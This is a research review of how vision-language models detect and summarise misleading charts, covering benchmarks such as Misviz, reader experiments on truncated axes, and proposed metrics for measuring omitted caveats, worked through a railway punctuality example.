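In a sample of 30 mistakes by GPT-4.1, 14 came from misapplying a definition, such as reporting a dual axis when a chart just had several lines. Ten came from misjudging the size of bars, slices or other shapes, and only two from misreading the axes. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had trouble locating defects. When Tonglet and colleagues asked it to draw boxes around them, the overlap with boxes drawn by people was only 13.1%. In one case it failed to mark the tick at which a truncated axis began.

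A model that applied the Misviz labels perfectly to the train chart would flag a truncated axis and inconsistent tick intervals, since the year labels jump from 2018 to 2022 without a wider space. These two flags match two of Summary B's three caveats, though the second doesn't tell a reader which years are missing. No Misviz label covers the third caveat, the new definition of "on time". Misviz excludes by design charts that mislead only in the context of a particular claim, and it has no category for notes that change the meaning of the numbers.

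### Captions that mislead about sound charts

Lalai, Shah and colleagues, in *When Visuals Aren’t the Problem*, test the text as well as the chart. Their 3,015 chart-caption pairs fall into four groups:

| | Sound caption | Misleading caption |
|---|---|---|
| Sound chart | 611 | 793 |
| Misleading chart | 1,110 | 501 |

Most of the misleading captions on sound charts come from a collection of COVID-19 posts on X (formerly Twitter). For misleading charts, the researchers wrote new captions with specific reasoning errors. Models received definitions of seven reasoning errors and seven design errors and had to list those that applied. Scores are F1, where 1 means perfect labelling.

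| Error | In the caption or the chart | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a cause without support | Caption | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Setting an arbitrary threshold | Caption | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Cherry-picking | Caption | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Questioning the data without evidence | Caption | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Misrepresenting a scientific study | Caption | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Ignoring statistical nuance | Caption | 0.11 | 0.13 |
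| Misreading the chart | Caption | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Dual axis | Chart | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Values shown as area or volume | Chart | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Truncated axis | Chart | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Inverted axis | Chart | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Unclear encoding | Chart | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Inappropriate encoding | Chart | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Uneven binning | Chart | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The models were best at detecting defects with a recognisable form. Two vertical axes are easy to see, and a causal claim often contains a word such as "because". An invented explanation for the railway's rise in punctuality would probably be easier to detect than any omission from Summary A.

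Cherry-picking is the closest of these errors to misleading omission, since a caption can highlight true figures and ignore the rest. Models scored about 0.5 on it when they knew the category and could see the chart, so they have some ability to recognise it. But Summary A covers all the plotted years, so it hardly counts as cherry-picking. Its missing caveat about the definition fits better under statistical nuance, which includes ignoring baselines and uncertainty. Both models scored close to zero on that category.

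Some of the lowest scores may be partly due to how rare the categories are, because a few false alarms sharply lower an F1 score when there are few true cases. In 1,168 misleading posts from the same COVID-19 collection, other researchers found only four examples of misreading the chart and three of uneven binning.

The list of errors could also count against a good summary, because one category covers captions that question the data without evidence. Summary B questions whether the railway's percentages are comparable, and its evidence is in a footnote. A model that missed the footnote could label this caveat as misleading.

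### False alarms on sound charts

Most models in Lalai and colleagues' study reported errors where there were none. Of the 611 pairs with a sound chart and a sound caption, Gemini 3 Pro wrongly flagged 53%, GPT-5 70% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 96%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model, flagged only 27%, but it also missed many real errors. A prompt that lists 14 possible errors may make a model more likely to report one.

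Misleading charts make up more than half of both test sets, which is unlikely to be true of charts in general. In a set of 1,000 charts with 100 misleading ones, a model that performed as GPT-o3 did on Misviz would correctly flag 90 of the misleading charts and wrongly flag about 280 of the 900 sound ones. Only about a quarter of its warnings would be justified. Lalai and colleagues therefore advise against using current models to moderate charts without human review.

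A false alarm in a summary would often do less harm than a wrongly removed post, but it would still mislead readers. For example, "The axis exaggerates the rise" is false if the axis starts at zero. A neutral statement such as "The axis starts at 88%" is safer because readers can check it, and its accuracy doesn't depend on whether anyone considers the design misleading.

### From labels to ordinary summaries

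Blasilli and Angelini (2026), in *True (VIS) Lies*, come closest to testing ordinary summaries. They gave 16 models 2,336 posts with charts about COVID-19, half of them misleading. The models had to describe and interpret each chart with its caption, draw their own conclusion, and then decide whether the chart was misleading.

Blasilli and Angelini warn the model in the prompt that the chart may be misleading and may contain distortions or manipulations, although they present the experiment as a test of whether models detect deception unprompted. An ordinary user asking for a summary would not give this warning.

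Even with it, the models did badly, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for chance. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had the highest score in either version of the test, at 0.231. That is equivalent to about 62% correct decisions if mistakes are split equally between the misleading and sound halves. GPT-o3's results on Misviz are equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.61. The posts were probably harder because charts of this kind often mislead through the argument in the caption, while Misviz contains only design defects.

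The models' explanations are perhaps more worrying than their scores. When Blasilli and Angelini mapped the explanations by meaning, those for misleading and sound charts formed a single dense cloud, because the models tended to give similar explanations for both. A summary that repeated such explanations for every chart would include caveats, but they wouldn't help a reader tell a misleading chart from a sound one.

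The scores come from the yes-or-no decisions, not the descriptions that preceded them. A model could describe the train chart much as Summary A does and still correctly classify the chart as misleading when asked. It would have detected the defect but left it out of the description, an omission that a clearer instruction might fix but better vision would not.

None of these studies measures how often a model mentions the defect when asked for an ordinary summary of a misleading chart. VisDeception's pairs would suit such a test. Someone could request summaries of the 100 truncated charts and their 100 faithful twins, without hinting at a defect, and count how many in each group contain a warning about exaggerated differences. If 40 summaries of truncated charts contained the warning but 35 summaries of faithful charts did too, the model would be giving it largely regardless of whether the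 chart was truncated.

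## Experiments on readers: when an omission misleads

A summary should include a caveat if readers would draw a wrong conclusion without it. The main experiments on this question vary the design of a chart or the wording of its title. None of them compares readers of a generated summary that includes its caveats with readers of the same summary without them, so applying their results to Summaries A and B requires inference.

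### How large a truncated difference looks

Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019), in *Truncating the Y-Axis*, showed 40 people bar and line charts with two or three values each. The axis started at 0, 25 or 50% and ended at 100%. Participants rated how different the first and last values were, or how quickly the values were changing, on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with each step of truncation. Starting the axis at 25% instead of zero raised ratings by an average of 0.36 points, although the changes in the data were the same size.

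That shift is small, but the truncation was also mild. An axis from 25 to 100% makes every difference a third taller, and one from 50 to 100% makes it twice as tall. The train chart's axis makes differences almost 16 times as tall as an axis from 0 to 94% would. That axis probably affects readers more, but 0.36 can't be scaled up in proportion because a five-point scale has a maximum.

Ratings did not differ significantly between bar and line charts, which counts against the common view that truncating the axis misleads only in bar charts. Redrawing the railway's figures as a line on the same axis would satisfy most style guides but might leave readers with the same impression.

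Truncation evidently misled the group as a whole even though most participants knew about it. In a quiz after the ratings, 31 of the 40 correctly answered the question about a truncated axis, and 45% mentioned the axes when asked about their strategy or anything odd in the charts.

Correll and colleagues do not call the higher ratings errors, because the right rating for a given change depends on the subject. They reproduce a *National Review* temperature chart whose axis starts at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which makes a warming trend almost invisible. A summary of that chart would need a caveat about the axis even though the axis starts at zero.

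### Broken axes, warnings and exact values

Designers sometimes mark a truncated axis with a visible break, or fade the bars at the bottom to suggest that they continue. Correll's team tested both designs on 32 people, and neither produced significantly lower ratings than ordinary truncated bars. The result was right at the conventional significance threshold (*p* = 0.05), so a small benefit remains possible, but follow-up comparisons found no reliable difference between any two designs.

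In a third experiment, 25 people estimated the values of the first and last bars before rating the change. They estimated the size of the change about equally well at every level of truncation, but still rated it as larger when the axis started higher.

This experiment is the best available evidence on whether the numbers in Summary A would correct the impression left by the train chart. It suggests that they would not fully correct it, but the evidence is indirect because participants read the values off the axis themselves, while Summary A states them in words. The experiment also did not test values printed above the bars.

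*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies in which 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger when the axis was truncated. The effect persisted after participants had learned about truncation. In the journal version (Yang, Restrepo and colleagues, 2021), an explanation immediately before the rating reduced the effect but did not remove it.

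Summary B's sentence about the axis is weaker than such an explanation because it states where the axis starts but not how that affects the chart's appearance. A reader who doesn't already know why a baseline matters may take "The axis starts at 88%, not zero" as a technical detail. "The axis starts at 88%, so a rise of four points looks fivefold" would be closer to what Yang's participants received.

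Showing readers an accurate chart seems to correct a misleading one better than words do. Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues compared four ways of correcting bar charts with manipulated vertical axes. All four helped, and an accurate replacement chart helped most. After a week, the benefit was smaller but still measurable. *A Lie Reveals the Truth* (2019) tested a related approach, showing the truncated view only temporarily, and reports less exaggeration under some conditions. A text summary can't replace the chart, so even a well-written caveat is probably only a partial remedy for a sighted reader.

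### Questions with a right answer

Truncation looks less harmful when researchers test accuracy instead of impressions. Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut*, analysed answers from 122 people about charts of monthly profits in two years. Each person did one of four tasks, such as saying which of two months had the larger difference in profit. On that task, truncation changed the success rate by at most one percentage point, which was within the margin of error.

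Comparing percentage changes was harder, and the effect on this task depended on where the axis was cut. Suppose a chart shows the railway beside a neighbour that improved from 90% to 95%, on an axis from 88% to 96%. The neighbour improved more, by 5.6% compared with the railway's 4.5%. But the railway appears to have improved more, because its bar grows by 400%, from one unit to five, while the neighbour's grows by 250%, from two units to seven.

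For first values *a* and *b* with rises of Δ*a* and Δ*b*, the drawn order changes when the axis starts at

*t* = (*a*Δ*b* − *b*Δ*a*) ÷ (Δ*b* − Δ*a*)

Here *t* is (89 × 5 − 90 × 4) ÷ (5 − 4), or 85%. An axis starting at 80% would exaggerate both rises but keep them in the right order. Compared with no truncation, the success rate fell by 12.5 percentage points when truncation reversed the order, but did not detectably fall when truncation preserved it.

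Long and Kay gave participants four practice questions, showed them the correct answers afterwards, and excluded those who failed attention checks. Someone scrolling past the train chart on a phone will be less careful than the remaining participants were.

Rho, Rau and colleagues (2024), in *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs*, came closer to that situation by telling students to work quickly. They analysed answers from 68 undergraduates, who each saw 112 charts. Half of the charts contained one of 14 misleading designs, and the other half showed the same data without it. They call the effect of truncated axes negligible, with odds ratios of 1.44 for bars and 1.51 for lines, but the published accuracies suggest otherwise.

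| Design | Correct, normal version | Correct, misleading version | Ratio reported | Ratio of the two accuracies | Odds ratio from the accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, truncated axis | 86.7% | 61.0% | 1.44 | 1.42 | 4.2 |
| Line, truncated axis | 87.8% | 59.1% | 1.51 | 1.49 | 5.0 |
| Line, two vertical axes | 80.8% | 16.1% | 6.26 | 5.0 | 22 |
| Line, inverted axis | 97.0% | 16.5% | 7.14 | 5.9 | 164 |
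| Line, irregular time intervals | 95.2% | 8.0% | 15.42 | 11.9 | 228 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies. An odds ratio compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each version, and for truncated bars it is about 4.2. The reported 1.44 is much closer to the plain ratio of the accuracies, 86.7 / 61.0 = 1.42. For all 14 designs together, the reported 1.85 is also much closer to the ratio of the average accuracies, 1.84.

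Rho and colleagues apparently judged these ratios on a scale meant for odds ratios, where anything below 1.68 is negligible and 4.2 is a medium effect. Regardless of the scale, a fall of 26 percentage points is not negligible, so this study does not support the claim that truncation barely misleads anyone.

Rho's result also need not contradict Long and Kay's. Rho's question about truncated bars required participants to work out a ratio between two values, and truncation distorts the ratio of the bar heights. Long and Kay found no loss mainly for differences, and truncating the axis doesn't change which difference is larger. A reader of the train chart could correctly say that punctuality rose by four points and still greatly overestimate the relative rise.

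The last row of the table, irregular time intervals, matters more for the train chart. This design was the most misleading of the 14, reducing accuracy from 95% to 8%. The train chart has the same kind of fault because its bars are evenly spaced despite the gap. Tonglet and colleagues also list missing data among the designs that are difficult for both people and models. The comparison is limited because Rho's charts were line charts and each question offered an answer that matched the distortion. Even so, if a developer has room for only one caveat about how the train chart is drawn, there is more reason to mention the gap than the axis.

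### Titles, framing and selection

Text beside a chart could strengthen or weaken a distortion. In *How People Are Influenced by Deceptive Tactics in Everyday Charts and Graphs*, Lauer and O'Brien (2020) randomly assigned 329 people to one of four treatments that varied the design of the charts and their titles. Each person answered questions about a bar, a line, a pie and a bubble chart. Misleading designs, such as truncated axes, led people to misinterpret all four types of chart. Neither exaggerated titles nor earlier coursework in data visualization made a significant difference.

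Titles may still affect where people look. Lauer and Sanchez (2023), in *What Eye Tracking Can Show Us About How People Are Influenced*, tracked the eyes of 57 people viewing four line charts without instructions. Participants spent significantly less time looking at both axes when the title was exaggerated. The evidence for two of Summary B's caveats, the 88% baseline and the missing years, is on the train chart's axes. A title such as "Punctuality soars" could therefore make readers less likely to notice the baseline and the missing years themselves.

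The two results are compatible because readers can spend less time looking at an axis and still give the same answer. A summary that says "rose sharply" might draw attention away from the axes as an exaggerated title does, although a title is shorter and readers usually see it first. Both studies varied how strongly a title was worded. Summary A misleads by omission, without exaggerated wording, so a finding that strongly worded titles are harmless would not show that Summary A is harmless.

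Selection and framing are common outside the laboratory. Lisnic and colleagues (2023), cited by Mahbub and colleagues in their work on how chart design misleads models, examined charts in Twitter posts about COVID-19 and found that breaking the rules of chart design was not the main way people misled with charts. One post used a Statista chart of total deaths in Sweden from 2010 to 2020 to argue that people were exaggerating the pandemic. The 2020 data were incomplete, so the chart understated that year's deaths and did not support the argument.

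Redrawing the axis would not have fixed this post, but a caveat that the 2020 figure does not cover the whole year would have. A program that summarized the chart without that caveat would repeat the post's mistake, even though every number in the summary would match the chart. The study analyzed only posts, so it can't show how many readers believed them. It does suggest that developers who test summaries only on charts with distorted axes will miss many of the omissions that people exploit in practice.

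### The reader who never sees the bars

A serious objection to requiring caveats in every summary is that some readers never see the chart. Someone who hears Summary A through a screen reader learns that punctuality rose from 89% to 93%, a modest change described by exact numbers. Telling them that the axis starts at 88% warns them about a distortion they never saw, one bar five times as tall as another.

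The objection is largely right about the axis. The results on truncation all come from people who could see a chart, and in Correll's third experiment the picture kept ratings high after people had worked out the numbers. Without a picture, there is no known reason for 89% and 93% to sound further apart than they are. Tonglet's team found that models do better with a table than with a truncated chart, which is consistent with this, though they tested models rather than people.

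That finding also limits the objection, because working from a table helped less with faults that remain in the table, such as concealed uncertainty. The train chart's missing years and changed definition would remain in any format. Exact values can't correct them and may make things worse, because "from 89% to 93%" sounds as if both figures were measured the same way.

The following table applies this reasoning to three kinds of reader. It is an argument from the evidence, not an experimental result.

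| Reader | Axis starts at 88% | 2019 to 2021 missing | New definition of "on time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the chart beside Summary A | Needed, because the bars exaggerate the rise | Needed, because the even spacing hides the gap | Needed, unless they read the footnote |
| Hears only Summary A | Of little use | Needed | Needed |
| Hears only "Punctuality rose sharply" | Useful, though the two percentages would help more | Needed | Needed |

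The third reader is the worst off, because "sharply" may repeat the bars' exaggeration and this reader has no axis to check it against. Adding the axis caveat would give this reader a reason to distrust the word. Replacing "sharply" with the two values would remove the problem.

Dropping the axis caveat for people who only hear the text would save only seven of Summary B's 55 words, while the other two caveats take up 25. The axis caveat is also of some use to a blind person who discusses the chart with sighted colleagues, since it explains why they talk about a dramatic improvement. Blind participants in Lundgard and Satyanarayan's survey valued such facts alongside trends.

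Researchers could test this reasoning directly by randomly giving people Summary A or B, with or without the train chart, and asking whether the trains had become more punctual. Suppose 70% of those with A and 50% of those with B said yes without reservation. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 93 people per group, or roughly 370 across all four, only slightly more than Lauer and O'Brien recruited. Finding that many blind participants would be much harder. Sighted people could fill the groups without a chart, but they have less practice at understanding data by ear.

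### What blind readers can check

Research on AI descriptions for blind readers has focused on producing the text. In *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains*, Cardia, Angileri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies of programs that describe charts, diagrams and other scientific images. They conclude that the work has had limited impact on users, that few datasets were designed with blind people's involvement, and that evaluations rely heavily on word-overlap scores, which are poor measures of whether people find a description useful or trust it. They searched in June 2025, so the review doesn't cover later studies.

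One of their recommendations is to let users control how much detail they hear. This would suit the axis caveat, which some people want and others find tedious. It is riskier for the changed definition. A person who hears "Punctuality rose from 89% in 2016 to 93% in 2024" has no reason to ask for more detail, because there is no sign that the measure changed. If a program offers a short and a long version, the definition belongs in the short one.

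*Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* cites work by Alharbi and colleagues on how blind users find, cross-check and contest errors in AI descriptions of what a camera captures. It also cites research suggesting that differences between several generated descriptions can help people judge how reliable the descriptions are.

Cross-checking works much better for errors than for omissions. If one description of the train chart gives 93% for 2024 and another gives 90%, the listener knows that at least one is wrong. If five descriptions all leave out the 10-minute limit, their agreement looks like confirmation. Models that learned from similar summaries might well all leave it out.

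A data table makes a blind reader less dependent on the summary. They can use it to check both percentages and spot the missing years, but they can't learn about the new definition unless someone has added the footnote. A screen reader skips the footnote if the railway prints it inside the image, but can read it aloud if it is ordinary text on the page, and then the reader doesn't need the summary to mention it.

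## Measures of completeness that could catch misleading omission

A metric can penalize a missing caveat only if someone has specified what the summary should disclose or has found out what readers conclude from the summary. Published methods for both exist in research on evaluating text summaries and checking political claims. The chart designs below are proposals built from those methods. Their scores for the train chart are calculations, some based on invented figures.

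### Published: recall of key facts

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, use a language model to compare a summary with a list of key facts. Each key fact is a short sentence with one piece of information about at most two or three people, places or things. The comparison gives two scores:

completeness = key facts that the summary conveys ÷ all key facts

conciseness = sentences that convey a key fact ÷ all sentences

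A separate check measures faithfulness, the share of sentences without a factual error. In one example, a three-sentence summary conveys three of four key facts, so its completeness is 75%, although only one of its sentences is correct. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) uses the first two scores to steer a summarization model and also notes that they don't assess faithfulness.

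Both measures depend on the list of key facts. Song, Su and colleagues prefer people to write it, because people understand the priorities of a field such as medicine or sales. If nobody writes one, a model can derive it from a reference summary. If Summary A is that reference, the list has three facts, A scores 100% on both measures, and the three caveats reduce B's conciseness to 50%. For *UniSumEval* (2024), several models proposed key facts, and people kept those that were significant, correct and relevant. This removes bad entries, but the list still omits any caveat that no model proposed.

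Counting facts also gives trivial and serious omissions the same weight. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this for summaries of doctor-patient conversations. A language model lists the facts in the conversation, finds those missing from the summary and draws up possible diagnoses. Each omitted fact adds 1 point to the summary's penalty if it is critical to the diagnosis, 0.5 if important and 0.1 otherwise. In one example, a woman complains of fatigue and dizziness. Omitting her low haemoglobin adds 1 point, her slightly reduced heart function 0.5, and the two cheeseburgers she ate on a trip 0.1. Two other minor omissions bring the total to 1.8.

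A fact can also get a high penalty if it is the only evidence for a diagnosis, even an unlikely one. When several facts point to the same problem, each gets a lower penalty, because a doctor could still recognise the problem if one were missing. By this reasoning, the railway's new definition of "on time" should get a high penalty, since readers couldn't infer it from anything else in Summary A, but the axis caveat should get a lower one, because readers can already see from the figures 89% and 93% that the rise is small.

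Schumacher and colleagues report that three doctors' assessments of 330 facts from 60 conversations broadly agreed with the metric. Its main weakness is that it adds omissions together, so ten trivial ones count as much as one critical one.

### Published: half-truth detection

*Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. Intention is a poor criterion for a program that summarizes charts, and Summary A misleads a reader whether or not the omission was intentional.

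*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) instead looks at the message that a claim implies. The paper calls an omitted fact critical if revealing it would significantly affect how plausible that message is. Its system, TRACER, looks for such facts in several steps. The table shows these steps applied by hand to the first sentence of Summary A.

| Step | Result for "Punctuality rose from 89% in 2016 to 93% in 2024" |
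|---|---|
| Separate the evidence that the claim presents from the evidence it leaves out | The claim presents two values. It leaves out the axis range, the missing years and the new definition. |
| Infer the implied message | "The trains became more punctual." |
| List what the message assumes, and ask whether it would hold if each assumption were false | It fails if "on time" meant different things in the two years. It holds if the bars don't start at zero. |
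| Reconsider the verdict | The new definition turns "true" into "half-true". |

The method excludes the axis caveat because it has no bearing on this message. The caveat would matter if the implied message were "The trains became dramatically more punctual". The method's reliability is therefore limited by how accurately it predicts what readers take away.

In a test on 2,000 political claims, adding TRACER to an existing fact-checking method, HiSS, raised the share of half-truths caught from 37.9% to 66.8%. Only 55.3% of the claims the combined system labelled half-true had that label in the data. The test is also weak evidence about false alarms on complete statements, because only 93 of the 2,000 claims were fully true. Charts pose a further difficulty because they don't come with the kind of rulings from which Tang, Wang and Tung took the implied messages in their dataset. Those rulings,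 by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, explain what is wrong with a claim.

Other systems look for omissions by comparing a news article with related coverage. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* infers why an article might have left something out. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) writes the missing fact as a sentence, which would suit chart summaries better because that sentence could serve as the caveat.

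### Published: the changed-verdict criterion

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes a test of whether missing context matters when a program splits a long answer into separate claims for fact-checking. For example, a program might extract "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A checker might then find that Smith opposes regulation of AI and call the claim false, so the missing context matters. But a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount needs no added context, because only one court fits.

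One approach treats missing context as a problem only if including it would change the verdict from true to false or the reverse. A model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible. The checker then looks for evidence on both the original and the rewritten claim and compares the verdicts. This replaces a subjective judgment about whether a claim has "sufficient" context.

Under a literal reading of the criterion, Summary A passes. A fuller version of its first sentence would say that the published figure rose from 89%, with a 5-minute limit, to 93%, with a 10-minute limit. Both versions are true. Adding any true caveat would give the same result, because the method requires the fuller version to entail the shorter one, so if the fuller one is true, the shorter one must be too.

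In one of the seven outcomes in the published scheme, the evidence found for the shorter claim supports that claim but not the fuller one. The train chart fits this outcome because the plotted values support Summary A's sentence, while the fuller version also needs the footnote. Metropolitansky and Larson call this outcome problematic when the reasons for a verdict matter as well as the verdict.

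The criterion would be more useful for summaries if it tested the reader's conclusion instead of the sentence. "The trains became more punctual" seems true to someone who has read only Summary A, but the footnote makes it impossible to tell whether they did. The published method does not include this extension.

### Published: soundness and misleadingness

In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) explain why a stricter check of each sentence can't solve the problem. A conclusion is sound if it follows logically from true premises, but people routinely infer more than logic allows. People who read that John fought with Marilyn and decided to leave her assume that the fight came first, and probably that it contributed to the decision. If John had already decided to leave before the fight, the sentence is true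 but misleads them.

In *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, a survey of 121 works, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) accept this as a real limit on checking by logic. They distinguish soundness, which is semantic and depends on what sentences mean, from misleadingness, which is pragmatic and depends on what readers infer. They add that the objection has less force for arithmetic claims, and cite a system that accepted none of 600 incorrect financial claims. That helps little with the train chart, because Summary A's arithmetic is right and the problem is what the railway counted.

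Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao propose a remedy, which they haven't tested. A language model lists the inferences that people would probably draw from a claim, a checker tests each one, and the score is the share that the evidence supports. From Summary A, the model might list four:

- The trains became more punctual. (Unsupported)
- Punctuality never fell below 89% between 2016 and 2024. (Unsupported)
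- More than nine in ten trains counted as on time in 2024. (Supported)
- The 2024 figure is the highest on the chart. (Supported)

Summary A would score 2/4. If the model added six trivial inferences that the chart supports, the score would rise to 8/10, so somebody must control which inferences go on the list. The model should also read the whole summary before drawing inferences. Otherwise it would draw the same unsupported inferences from B's first sentence as from A's, and B would get no credit for its caveats.

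### Proposed: caveat recall

The simplest way to adapt key-fact recall to charts is to list only caveats:

caveat recall = required caveats that the summary states ÷ all required caveats

Scored on the three caveats for the train chart, Summary A gets 0/3 and Summary B gets 3/3. Leaving out one caveat, such as a definition, lowers this score by a third. The same omission can have little effect on ChartFI-Bench's Coverage, which compares a summary with a full reference description, because that description may also contain twenty facts that are harmless to leave out.

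People can write the list by hand from the chart and its notes. The survey by Kekatos and colleagues offers a partial checklist of five things a claim must specify before anyone can check it: quantifier, interval, population, measure and data revision. The missing years fall under interval and the new definition under measure. None of the five covers the truncated axis, so a checklist for charts would also need an item for how the chart is drawn.

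A detector of misleading design could write the list with less effort, but it would miss many defects. Tonglet and colleagues chose the 12 defects in Misviz from a taxonomy of 74, and those 12 account for 62.3% of the cases in the collection on which the taxonomy is based. Adding more categories could reduce accuracy, since models in an earlier study that they cite did worse as the prompt listed more types of defect.

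A detector's false alarms are worse than its misses because they reward false statements. If the detector misses the new definition, the list has two items, and a copy of Summary B without that caveat gets a perfect 2/2. If it reports a second vertical axis that doesn't exist, the list has four items. Summary B then scores 3/4, and adding a false sentence about a second axis would raise its score to 4/4. A person should therefore confirm every item, and developers should report caveat recall together with a factual-consistency score.

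Caveat recall is undefined for a chart that needs no caveats, because the formula divides zero by zero. Leaving such charts out of the average would let a program add needless warnings to them without lowering its score.

### Proposed: a reader test

A reader test measures what people conclude from a summary. Some people, or a model, answer questions from the summary alone. Others answer the same questions from the data and notes. The difference between the two sets of answers shows what the summary did not convey.

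Parts of this method are well established. In 2020, *CapWAP* judged captions by whether they supported correct answers to questions about an image. *CaptionQA* (2025) does this on a much larger scale. A language model answers its 33,027 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image, from the caption alone. Models that did almost equally well on ordinary tests with images differed by up to 32% in how useful their captions were. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) applies the same procedure to several benchmarks, including the chart questions in ChartQA.

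These benchmarks measure whether a caption preserves details. Summary A would lose points on a question about the value for 2017, even though that omission is harmless, and get full marks on a question about the best year. A test for misleading omission must include questions about conclusions and allow "can't tell" as an answer.

| Question | Likely answer from Summary A | Answer from the data and notes |
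|---|---|---|
| Did the trains become more punctual between 2016 and 2024? | Yes | Can't tell, because the definition changed |
| Was punctuality at least 89% in every year from 2016 to 2024? | Yes | Can't tell, because three years are missing |
| Did the figure rise by more than a tenth of its 2016 level? | No | No |

Summary A does no harm on the last question, because its readers can work out the answer from the two percentages. Readers who also see the exaggerated bars may well answer yes, so the test must specify whether readers have the chart. The informed group should get a table instead of the chart, since truncated axes affect even people who know about them. The questions must also not give away the answer. For example, "Did the definition of 'on time' change?" would alert readers to a possibility that Summary A doesn't mention.

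The closest published work is by Li and colleagues, who compared what a model infers from a news preview with what it infers from the full article. Three people checked the results, and their judgments of which previews mislead matched the automatic ones more than 94% of the time. This is encouraging for using models as readers, although the benchmark leaves out doubtful cases.

Other results suggest that model readers can be too quick to classify content as misleading. The step-by-step reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B caught far more of the misleading previews than the ordinary version, but it also wrongly flagged 32% of the harmless ones, compared with 5% for the ordinary version. A model with this tendency might answer "can't tell" after reading Summary A, on the grounds that definitions sometimes change. Summary A would then get a good score even though it misleads ordinary people.

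Giving models different roles may help, but only to a limited extent. In *Detecting and Understanding Ambiguity in Visualizations with Role-Playing Vision Language Model Interpretations*, Chan, Kuo and colleagues (2026) have models interpret charts as people with various jobs and concerns. They call these readers probes for finding possible interpretations, and warn against using them to estimate how real audiences will react. They also cite a study of bar charts in which models' takeaways were generally less diverse than people's and less affected by changes in layout. If that holds for truncated axes, tests with model readers will underestimate how much people need the axis caveat.

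### Proposed: weights from readers' answers

The reader test can also show how much each caveat should count. Let *p* be the share of informed readers who answer yes to a question, *r* the share among readers of Summary A, and *r*ᵢ the share among readers of Summary A with caveat *i* added. The weight of the caveat is how far it moves readers towards the informed answer:

*w*ᵢ = |*r* − *p*| − |*r*ᵢ − *p*|, or 0 if this is negative

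weighted caveat recall = Σ *w*ᵢ over the caveats stated ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ over all required caveats

The following figures are invented. Asked whether the trains became more punctual, 10% of informed readers and 70% of Summary A's readers say yes.

| Caveat added to Summary A | Readers who say yes | Weight, in points | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis starts at 88% | 68% | 2 | 0.05 |
| 2019 to 2021 missing | 60% | 10 | 0.25 |
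| New definition of "on time" | 42% | 28 | 0.70 |

Summary A still scores 0 and Summary B still scores 1, but a summary with only the axis caveat now scores 0.05, and one with only the definition scores 0.70. Unlike MED-OMIT's fixed penalties, these weights come from measured answers. Dividing by their total keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The choice of questions can change how the caveats rank. Suppose researchers also ask whether punctuality was at least 89% in every year, and 5% of informed readers say yes, compared with 60% of Summary A's readers. Adding the caveat about missing years lowers that 60% to 15%, a shift of 45 points, while adding either of the other two caveats changes nothing. Averaged over both questions, the shift is now 27.5 points for the missing years, 14 for the definition and 1 for the axis.

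The formula turns disputes over what is material into disputes over which questions matter, though it doesn't settle them. The railway might object that no passenger cares about 2020, and a passengers' association might answer that the worst year matters most. If researchers publish the result for each question, readers of the study can apply their own priorities. They can't do this with a list of required caveats, because somebody has already decided what belongs on it.

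Caveats can also overlap. The missing years and the new definition both cast doubt on the step from 90% to 92%, so a reader who knows about one may learn less from the other. Testing all eight combinations of the three caveats would reveal such overlap, but it would need twice as many groups of readers as testing Summary A alone and with one caveat at a time.

Longer summaries have an advantage under any recall measure, and a text that copied every note on the chart would score 1. A word limit prevents this. Summary A has 23 words, so a limit of 30 leaves room for seven, the length of either the axis caveat or the missing-years caveat. Adding either one would give an unweighted recall of 1/3. With the weights in the table, a writer would do better to shorten the third caveat to "The lateness limit doubled in 2022", which takes six words and scores 0.70. Li and colleagues let a model add at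 most three words when correcting a headline, which would still be enough for a useful hint, as in "Punctuality rose from 89% in 2016 to 93% in 2024 under looser rules."

### Proposed: a paired test

A paired test examines the program that writes summaries, not a single summary. Researchers use the same prompt to request summaries of an altered and an unaltered version of a chart, as suggested earlier for the truncated charts that Mahbub and colleagues paired with faithful ones. The two versions can also differ in a footnote or a gap. Over many pairs, the score is

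share of altered charts whose summary states the caveat − share of unaltered charts whose summary states it

The table gives three examples.

| Difference between the two charts | What should change in the summary |
|---|---|
| The bars start at 88% instead of zero | It adds where the axis starts. The values and adjectives stay the same. |
| The footnote gives a 5-minute limit before 2022 instead of a 10-minute limit throughout | It adds the new definition and stops treating 2016 and 2024 as directly comparable. |
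| Three of nine bars are missing, and the others close the gap | It names the missing years. |

Both charts in the second row have a footnote. If only one did, a program could pass by mentioning any footnote it found, regardless of its content. The comparison in the third row is less clean because removing bars also removes data, so other sentences in the summary may also need to change. Language models also word their output differently between runs, so researchers should request several summaries of each chart before attributing a difference to the alteration.

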